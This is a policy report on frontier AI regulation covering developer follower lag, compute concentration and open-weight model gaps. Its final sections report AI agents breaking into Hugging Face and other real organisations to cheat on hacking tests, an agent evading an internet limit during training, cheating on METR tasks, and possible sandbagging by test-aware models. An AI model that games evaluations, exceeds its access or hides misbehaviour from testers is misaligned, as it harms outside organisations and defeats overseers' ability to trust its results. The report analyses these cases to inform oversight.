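Follower lag is the time between the first model reaching a capability level and the next developer, or class of developers, matching it. It measures how long a new capability stays limited to a few developers.

OpenAI's o1 is a good example because it was well ahead of its rivals. OpenAI released the tested version on 17 December 2024, and it scores 142.7 in Epoch AI's June 2026 table. Among the nine developers above, Google reached that score second, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, 98 days later. Anthropic followed in May and xAI in early July. Alibaba was fifth, on 25 July, 220 days after o1.

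Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all reached the level in November and December. Meta was ninth, on 8 April 2026, almost 16 months after o1. A tenth would have to come from outside this group, and one such developer, France's Mistral, was still more than seven points short when it released Medium 3 in May 2025. Including other developers could only shorten these lags, since one of them might have reached the level earlier.

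Small changes in the test greatly change individual companies' positions. If a model only has to come within one point of o1, the second developer to qualify is Anthropic, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. DeepSeek moves from seventh to fourth, and its lag falls from almost a year to a little over five months. The date when the fifth developer qualifies moves by only 16 days, so a regulator would do better to monitor that date than any one company's position.

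Wealth alone doesn't explain the order. Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, took longer than Moonshot or DeepSeek.

Measuring the lag for a single follower is harder because models come out at intervals and rarely get identical scores. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three options: compare the follower with the leading model just above it, compare it with the one just below it, or fit smooth trends to both groups. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.4. Gemini 3 Pro, the first leading model above that score, came out five months earlier, and GPT-5 Pro, the last one below it, came out about six and a half months earlier. Kimi K2.6 was also 6.5 points behind the leader on its release date, equivalent to about five and a half months at 14 points a year. The choice of method makes little difference here,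 but it would matter more after a long gap between releases.

The fifth developer's seven-month lag is short compared with the time it takes to write a law. New York took nine months after passing the RAISE Act to settle its final text. If a dangerous ability spread as o1's general capability did, a legislature that began work when one company had it would finish when at least five did. General scores can't show whether dangerous abilities spread at that rate. Copies may spread even faster if a developer publishes a model's weights. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026.

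### The lead changes often, mostly among the same companies

GPT-4 had the highest score on Epoch AI's index for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by June 2026, and the typical model led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In that period, o1 led the longest, for a little over three months.

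This count is of models rather than developers, so it includes cases where a company overtook itself, as when OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5. Since o1, the top place has moved mostly among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Judging by a headline in Epoch AI's list of new work, the top two models in the index in November 2026 again appear to be from Anthropic and OpenAI. A rule that named the most capable model would be out of date within weeks, but a list of the companies likely to build the next one would have needed few changes in two years.

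Sources disagree about whether Chinese developers belong on that list. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and December 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. But Stanford University's AI Index, as quoted by Business Today (2026), found that the gap "has effectively closed". According to Stanford, the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026.

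Part of the disagreement comes from the units. In the table above, Alibaba's best model is 8.1 points below the leader, a gap of only 5% but equal to about seven months of progress at the index's usual rate. The percentage also means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The claim that the countries have traded the lead is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's data, and presumably comes from a different measure of performance.

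On either account, a short list of developers within a year of the frontier must include Chinese companies. Four of the nine developers in the table are Chinese. A regulator in California could find it much harder to get quarterly risk summaries from them than from OpenAI, so it may be able to supervise only some of the developers near the frontier.

### Money and machines

Computing power and money are far more concentrated than scores. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. In Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, private companies' share of computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, leaving a smaller share for universities and governments. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in that dataset, and China had 15%.

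Individual sites show the same gap. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the world's largest AI data centre, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of its capacity. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, if current trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Very few companies could raise that much.

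However, developers can build models on computers they don't own, as Anthropic does with Amazon's. The 71% figure shows that access depends on a few owners, but those owners could rent to many developers if they chose to.

Leading also takes much more computing power than following. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scores within a third of a point of GPT-5, which came out more than eight months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that V4-Pro used about a seventh as much training compute. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but better methods and distillation would produce a gap in this direction.

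A company can also cross a legal threshold without spending billions. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, and California later adopted it. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a final training run of that size would cost about $70 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a quarter. The true cost is higher, because a company would also have to pay for staff, data and many failed experiments. Even so, the budgets of the largest developers are a poor guide to who can afford to cross the threshold.

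Revenue has also been rising. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that it was growing roughly threefold a year, about as fast as investment in the largest clusters. At that rate, a company with $56 million in revenue would reach California's $500 million threshold in two years. Like the compute threshold, a fixed revenue threshold will cover more companies over time, including some that legislators in 2025 would have called small.

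### Which rules need which list

The claim that two or three companies usually build the most capable model is the best supported, both by how the lead has changed hands and by the cost of the largest clusters. It is enough for a government that wants to test each new leading model before release, because agreements with those companies would cover most new dangers when they first appear. The federal scheme for early access to frontier models depends on this claim, which would fail if a company outside the group took the lead. A single such case would be reason enough to review the scheme.

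Counting by follower lag gives a longer list, with around nine or ten companies within a year of the leader. That is still few enough for a negotiated code, provided the Chinese developers take part, but too many for a plan that relies on a dangerous ability staying with its first developer. Such a plan no longer works if the fifth developer catches up in less time than a regulator needs to respond, so the indicator to watch is how long the fifth developer takes.

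The assumption that few models exceed the threshold is the weakest. It was already doubtful for a threshold of 10^25 in mid-2025, when 33 models were known to exceed that level, and the projections suggest that it will fail for 10^26 before 2030 even if spending stalls. Supervising models individually depends on this assumption, so the AI Office could track the number of systemic-risk models still on the market per member of its safety staff.

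The assumption in California's SB 53 is that small companies will not train models above 10^26 operations. This has held so far, since the known developers above that threshold are large or very well funded. The state could easily detect a failure by recording the first developer above the threshold with revenue below $500 million. Such a company would have only the law's basic duties, however dangerous its model.

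## Evidence from release and security records: do model weights stay closed?

A regulator can learn whom to supervise by counting developers, but supervision can continue after a model's release only if those developers still control the model.

### What a developer gives up

A developer can meet some legal duties, such as testing a model, writing a safety framework and publishing a report, whether or not it then gives the weights away. Other duties, such as reducing a model's risks and reporting incidents, last as long as people use the model. To meet them, a developer may have to withdraw the model, correct it, monitor its use or restrict who has access.

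Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose all four options once they publish the weights. The table lists these options beside the duties that rely on them.

| Control | Duty that relies on it | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
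| Withdrawing a model | Reducing systemic risk in the EU | The developer can stop offering the model, but existing copies keep working |
| Correcting it | Reducing risk; following a safety framework | The developer can publish a safer version, but users can keep the old one |
| Monitoring use | Reporting serious incidents | The developer sees only what happens on its own service |
| Restricting access | Safeguards promised in a framework, such as banning abusive customers | A licence can forbid harmful uses, but enforcing it is hard |

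The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, studied the problem for President Biden in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA's report gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral published through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. A site such as Hugging Face can remove a model, but anyone who has already downloaded it can pass it on.

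NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so a takedown request could reach more of their users than it would for a small model run on personal computers. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

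The premise that weights stay closed combines four claims: frontier developers don't publish their weights, models with published weights stay far behind closed ones, nobody steals the closed weights, and the same capability doesn't reach other people by another route. A law that relies on withdrawing a dangerous model needs all four to be true, because otherwise the dangerous capability may remain available after the model is withdrawn.

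### Who publishes and who doesn't

The leading American companies keep their best models closed. According to Epoch AI's data from May 2026, customers could use the top models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta only through an API, an interface to a model that runs on the developer's servers.

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, but withheld those of Muse Spark in April 2026. OpenAI had moved the other way, publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, though it kept the weights of GPT-5 closed when it released that model two days later. The open model was well short of OpenAI's best. It scores about nine points below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, equivalent to almost eight months of progress at the index's recent rate.

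Alibaba published the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025, but two months later it released Qwen3-Max through an API only. Moonshot restricted the use of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, then released Kimi K2.5 without those restrictions in January 2026. A regulator therefore has to check each release rather than classify a company once as open or closed.

*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours market competition, says the leading American labs don't open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. It describes American open releases as voluntary one-offs that other companies can't plan around.

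Whether the first claim holds depends on the law's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the main Chinese open models of early 2026 were trained with far less than California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Kimi K2.5, for instance, took about 5.8 × 10^24. The largest known training run produced Grok 4, a closed model. So the claim appears to hold for the models California covers, mainly because the well-known open models fall outside the law. It is already false in the EU, because Llama 3.1 405B has open weights and is well above the threshold there.

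The supply of open models also depends heavily on China, whose government could restrict it. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert consider the alarm over this proposal overblown, because it promises automatic approval for open-source technology, but they report that others think Beijing could later use the framework to impose real controls. If it did, the gap between open and closed models might widen without any change in the technology.

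### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. The four-month lag in the previous section is Epoch AI's later estimate, for January to May 2026.

To calculate the later figure, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and found the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times using random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as caught up if it won in at least 5% of the resamples.

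That test is generous to open models. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher than the older leader's, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch AI also measured the gap in points. It averaged eight points between January and May, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The earlier gap was about seven points, which is within the later estimate's 90% confidence interval of seven to 11. These figures therefore don't establish that open models are falling further behind.

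Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may understate the gap between open and closed models. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for public ones. Leading companies also sometimes hold back their most capable models, so the comparison leaves those models out.

In July 2026, AISI reported the results of directly testing the hacking ability of two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The first part had 70 short tasks. The easiest need only a technical background, and the hardest need ten years of security experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

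The second part used simulated computer networks that a model had to attack from start to finish without help. One has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not at the frontier in hacking. AISI's overall range of four to seven months therefore seems too favourable to V4-Pro on the longer attacks.

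AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But the networks had no active defenders. AISI also cautions that the results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability it saw that April in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Other methods give different answers for the same models. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. The model scored 51, though, while the best closed model scored 60. An average can also hide long waits. On WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, open models took more than a year to reproduce GPT-4's capability, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

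Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the latest estimate of the lag in months, an October 2026 finding that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months in hacking.

| Measurement | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, 2023 to October 2025 | The best on each date | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability, January to May 2026 | The best on each date | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
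| AISI, hacking, 2025 | Those released from January to September | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, long attacks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| yaroslavvb, general capability, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

By late 2026, Moonshot's Kimi models were among the strongest with open weights. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same week that Mistral published those of its Large 4. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research.

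It was further behind on broader tests. In November it scored 61.5 on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark that covers coding, mathematics, long documents, following instructions and avoiding false statements. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon led with 73.6, according to 快科技's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 59.0 and GLM-5.3 scored 50.7.

Users notice a smaller difference. On Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, Gemini 4 Carbon led in the last full week of November with 1,527 points, and the earlier Kimi K3 was 22nd with 1,488, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). If the scores work like chess ratings, that 39-point gap means voters would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to Kimi K3 about 56% of the time.

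Government testers found a wider gap in hacking ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3 and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models, The Decoder reports. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

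So the second claim is true only in a weak form, because open models are behind by only months. The lag also does not measure how dangerous those models are. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the leading model, and Z.ai cannot recall it because its weights are public.

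### Theft and leaks

In March 2023, an early version of Meta's Llama leaked online, according to a news report cited by NTIA. This shows that weights can get out without the developer's consent, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens or how well today's leading companies protect models worth far more.

A year without publicly reported thefts of model weights would be weak evidence that none took place. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original file in place, so the developer may not notice. Even if it does, California's reporting duty doesn't apply until someone gets hurt.

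The lag between closed and open models affects how much a theft matters. If open models will have an ability in five months anyway, stolen weights give the thief about five months' advantage. That could still be serious if the thief is a government planning a cyberattack. A theft matters most after a jump like the one in April 2026, when a closed model can do things that no open model is close to matching. A regulator with few inspectors should check the security of those models most closely.

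A spy agency that steals model weights has reason to keep them to itself, whereas a leak like Llama's makes them available to anyone. Incident reports would be more useful if they recorded whether the weights had been published or only stolen.

### Other routes

A company can obtain a capability without holding a model's weights, for example by distillation, which uses the model's outputs. The US government says this is happening. In April 2026 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of taking American labs' intellectual property on an "industrial scale", according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. In July the Treasury secretary said that Chinese companies guilty of theft by distillation could face sanctions. These are accusations, and even perfect security for the weights would not prevent the distillation they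 describe.

Another way is to build on an open model. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built a coding model on Kimi K2.5, whose estimated compute is about a seventeenth of California's threshold. Unless Anysphere added an enormous amount of further training, the state's frontier duties don't apply to the resulting model.

Such use is common. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a report by two US House committees, released that November. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models, 60% of American usage in August went to open models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that this figure could greatly understate the total, because OpenRouter can't see usage by companies that run a model on their own machines. The model's developer can't see that usage either, which is why monitoring is so hard to restore once it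 is lost.

Hardware also becomes less of a barrier over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. The fourth claim is the weakest, and the previous section's figures on rival developers' lag are evidence against it.

### The argument over open weights

Open models have benefits, and AISI acknowledges several. Anyone can run them without sending data to the developer, which matters to a hospital or a bank. The developer also can't change or discontinue them, which makes them dependable for users but troubles regulators.

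Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to a model's weights. NTIA adds that openness lets outsiders examine models for security flaws and bias, and that academics have long built on shared resources.

The competition argument for open models is mostly about price. The Manhattan Institute argues that because any company with servers can host an open model, hosts push each other's prices towards the cost of computing. American closed models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese models, according to Uren. Low prices help attackers as well as honest customers. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro.

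Defenders use open models against attacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into the company in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

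Both could be right about different defenders. A technology company with its own engineers can start using a new model quickly, while a hospital may be running software it hasn't updated for months. The Firefox result supports Papadatos here, since those attacks worked after a fix was published but before it reached people's computers.

Release is irreversible, and this has to be weighed against its benefits. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after a developer publishes a model, nobody can retrieve the copies. A government that restricts a model and later finds it harmless can lift the restriction, though researchers and businesses will have lost time. The benefits don't outweigh the irreversibility, because most of them would still be available after a delay. For example, a bank that wants to keep its data private can wait three months for testing to finish.

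However, a delay in one country might achieve little. NTIA warned in 2024 that restrictions on weights depend on international agreement, and this is even more obvious now that most leading open models come from China.

### The NTIA programme

NTIA's 2024 report is the closest any government has come to applying Leveson's kind of planning to this premise. Executive Order 14110 called for the report, which NTIA published in July after receiving 332 public comments. NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting them.

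NTIA chose monitoring because it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It judged open models by their marginal risk, the danger they add beyond closed models and other existing technology. It also argued that a ban would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to decide.

The plan was to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it. To collect evidence, the government would encourage audits and disclosure, or compel them where appropriate, including for closed models. It would also support research and keep a list of specific risks. Each risk would have one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses.

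Some of NTIA's indicators were technical, such as whether AI agents could act on the world outside the computer. Others were social, such as how widely people had adopted a system, or how easily someone could get the physical materials for a weapon. NTIA also proposed tracking what closed models could do, to predict what open models would be able to do later. This kind of "leading indicator" forecasts a capability, unlike Leveson's, which shows that an assumption is failing.

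At the evaluation stage, officials would measure the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time between a capability appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones. Restrictions work best within that period, because afterwards it may be impossible to withdraw the capability. NTIA wanted definitions that went beyond size and compute, noting that Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to count as a dual-use foundation model under the executive order, yet beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

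Action could mean licensing models before release or allowing access only through a developer's servers. It could also leave the models alone and instead restrict laboratory materials or strengthen the systems under threat.

In an appendix, NTIA works through one risk, that AI helps more people make a weapon. The first indicator is how much training a person would need even with the model's help, from a specialised doctorate to no special education. The second is how hard the materials are to get, from heavily regulated suppliers to a local shop. A grid combines the two. If success required both a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government would do nothing. If a person with a master's degree could succeed using materials that no law restricts, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials. NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left specialists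 to set the real thresholds.

This includes most of what Leveson asks for. It links each warning sign to a planned response and assumes that some agency will be responsible for each risk. But it sets no date for checking anything, and the responses are options that the agency "may or may not decide to recommend". An official under pressure could therefore see a threshold crossed and choose to wait.

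NTIA acknowledged two further weaknesses. The government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks, and the evidence that would justify restricting weights might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. The programme would then detect the failure too late to reverse it.

The order behind the report lasted only six more months, and NTIA's recommendations were never binding. Some of the evidence-gathering is happening anyway. CAISI has tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 against closed models, and AISI and Epoch AI now publish estimates of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. The estimated lag is four to seven months, which is less time than most legislatures need to act.

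It is much harder to find cases where evidence led to action. In August 2026 the White House settled the details of its voluntary scheme for testing advanced models before release and decided to exempt open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Only closed American models with leading hacking abilities would go to the government for review, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026).

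NTIA's reasoning partly justifies this, since tests of closed models show what open models will probably be able to do next. But these tests don't show whether a particular open model can do those things yet, and testing before release is the one safeguard that publishing the weights doesn't remove.

Other American measures respond instead to concerns about Chinese technology. Brand and Lambert report that the Department of Homeland Security has restricted DeepSeek in federal civilian procurement, and officials have discussed requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. According to Reuters, the disclosure plan is meant to discourage reliance on Chinese technology. It would apply to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen to answer customers' questions, even if the model is harmless, but it would not cover the use of a dangerous American open model.

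## Evidence from incidents and tests: does danger begin at release, and can tests reveal it?

A developer that keeps its weights closed can still withdraw a model after release. Withdrawal is soon enough only if the model did no serious harm before release and tests showed the developer what it was releasing. Frontier AI laws rely on both assumptions, and events in 2026 bear on each.

### Harm before release

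In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. The agents, which are models that use software tools and work through a task on their own, were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and looked for the answers. OpenAI (2026) reports that they took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database, partly using stolen credentials and previously unknown security flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents and a joint effort over several days to make the test's scorer accept cheating.

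The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI calls only the prototype "pre-release", which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. For the test, OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking.

Anthropic then searched its own records. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

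In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real. The earliest incidents occurred in April. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

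The Press Trust of India reported another case that September, in which an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a limit on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The incident fell far short of serious harm, but it happened while OpenAI was still training the model.

| Model | When the incident happened | Could a report due at release have given a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prototype | During an internal test | No, because OpenAI never planned a release |
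| GPT-5.6 Sol | During an internal test, apparently after release | Only if it covered use without the normal safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | During tests that Anthropic does not date against their releases | Only if the release came first |
| Anthropic's research model | During a test | No, because Anthropic had not released it |
| OpenAI's agent in September | During training | No, because training was still under way |

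Few legal duties applied at these stages. New York's and Illinois' laws were not yet in force, and it is doubtful whether the EU's extra duties apply to a prototype that its developer will never sell. California's SB 53 was in force, and it requires developers to submit summaries of risk from internal use and to report certain incidents. These include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which might describe what happened in July. Neither company's public account mentions a report to any authority.

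Defenders of the present laws can therefore say that at least one of them doesn't assume danger begins at release. But California's summaries can cover only risks the developer has noticed. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the behaviour behind the break-in emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Similarly, Anthropic found its April incidents in late July, so a reporting deadline that ran from discovery would have started about three months after they happened.

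Developers also use unreleased models for work other than testing. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's staff were working with several unreleased models, one of which had finished training in July and was still unreleased in early November. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates are unreliable, but they suggest that staff use these models heavily. A law whose duties start at release would not cover months of this work.

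### What an incident can prove

If a law assumes that no model causes real damage before release, the break-ins by Anthropic's research model and OpenAI's prototype are enough to refute that assumption.

The known incidents don't refute the narrower premise that a catastrophe requires a release, because none came close to the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that SB 53 calls catastrophic. One could still reasonably argue that harm on that scale needs many users, or one determined attacker with access to the model. That argument is weaker since July, when the agents found previously unknown flaws in real systems without anyone directing them to attack Hugging Face.

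A single incident like the Hugging Face case also can't show how often such break-ins happen in tests. Anthropic's disclosure is more useful because it says how many runs the company checked. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and six of them led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500.

That rate applies only to Anthropic's hacking tests. Four of the six runs hit the same company in the same fictional scenario, so they are closer to one event than to four. The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds for customers, which Anthropic says would have blocked the attacks. The rate for ordinary customers is therefore probably much lower, but these runs can't show how much lower.

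The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically. If developers also counted runs without incidents, regulators could compare incident rates between companies and over time. Without that count, a rise in incidents might only mean that companies were running more tests or looking harder.

### What METR's clock measures

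METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks and records how long each task takes them. It then runs a model on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model takes.

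The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR expects horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and has found that models do worse on messier tasks. A regulator can therefore infer little from a ten-hour horizon in software about how much help a model could give in a biology laboratory.

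Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR used until November 2026, only five took people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. With so few long tasks, one surprising success or failure can move that end of the curve a long way, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. The human times are uncertain too. When METR (2026) introduced the suite in January, only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had only estimates.

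These weaknesses combined when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
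| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, and at that rate a 24-fold difference equals about a year and a half of progress. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so it isn't a neutral compromise either. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

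The most useful figure depends on what someone wants to know. An employer who needs working software should count cheating as failure. But for a regulator worried about hacking, the ability to find hidden code is part of the danger, and counting it as failure hides that ability.

METR published these results on 26 June, less than two weeks before the Hugging Face incident, in which agents running partly on the same model broke into a company to cheat on another test. METR did not predict a break-in, and the connection is easier to see in hindsight, but its written account of the cheating gave a better warning than the 11.3-hour figure did. METR was also reassured that OpenAI had caught misbehaviour inside the company through its monitoring. That judgement looks too generous now that OpenAI has acknowledged missing several signs.

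METR has since changed the suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks take people far longer than the old ones, and some require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Longer tasks solve the problem only for a while, because with horizons doubling every four months, a suite with tasks four times as long would give METR about eight more months.

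Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that used its maker's own features, but 62.7% with the neutral standard harness. If a developer tests a model with a poor harness before release, a customer with a better one may later find abilities that the tests missed.

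Even good tests may not inform the public. OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information, although METR says OpenAI's review did not change them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check the evidence behind them.

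### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. It can distort results because the model may behave better than it would in real use, or may deliberately do worse at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. In its February progress report, METR (2026) had already warned that capable models might hold back in tests, and it has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch this. The problem seems to be growing. In its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

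Signs that a model knows it is being tested don't prove that it changes its answers. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did change its answers in tests of biological danger. Its scores fell slightly on some of OpenAI's own tests, while two outside groups found large improvements (Sequitur Research) and a mixture of gains and losses (SecureBio). Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could explain this pattern, but so could differences between the groups' tests. To find out, researchers would need to give the model the same tasks with and without clues that it is being tested, and compare the scores.

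Good behaviour in tests is just as hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task attacks targets without permission. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This is probably a real improvement, since chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. But the strength of a zero result depends on the number of attempts. A model that passes 300 independent attempts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1%. thezvi also describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of being tested, so some of its restraint may not carry over to real use.

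METR says it might become more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to hide it. That worry is reasonable, but it means evaluators can't tell from a clean result whether a model misbehaves less or hides it better unless they have deeper access to the developer's systems.

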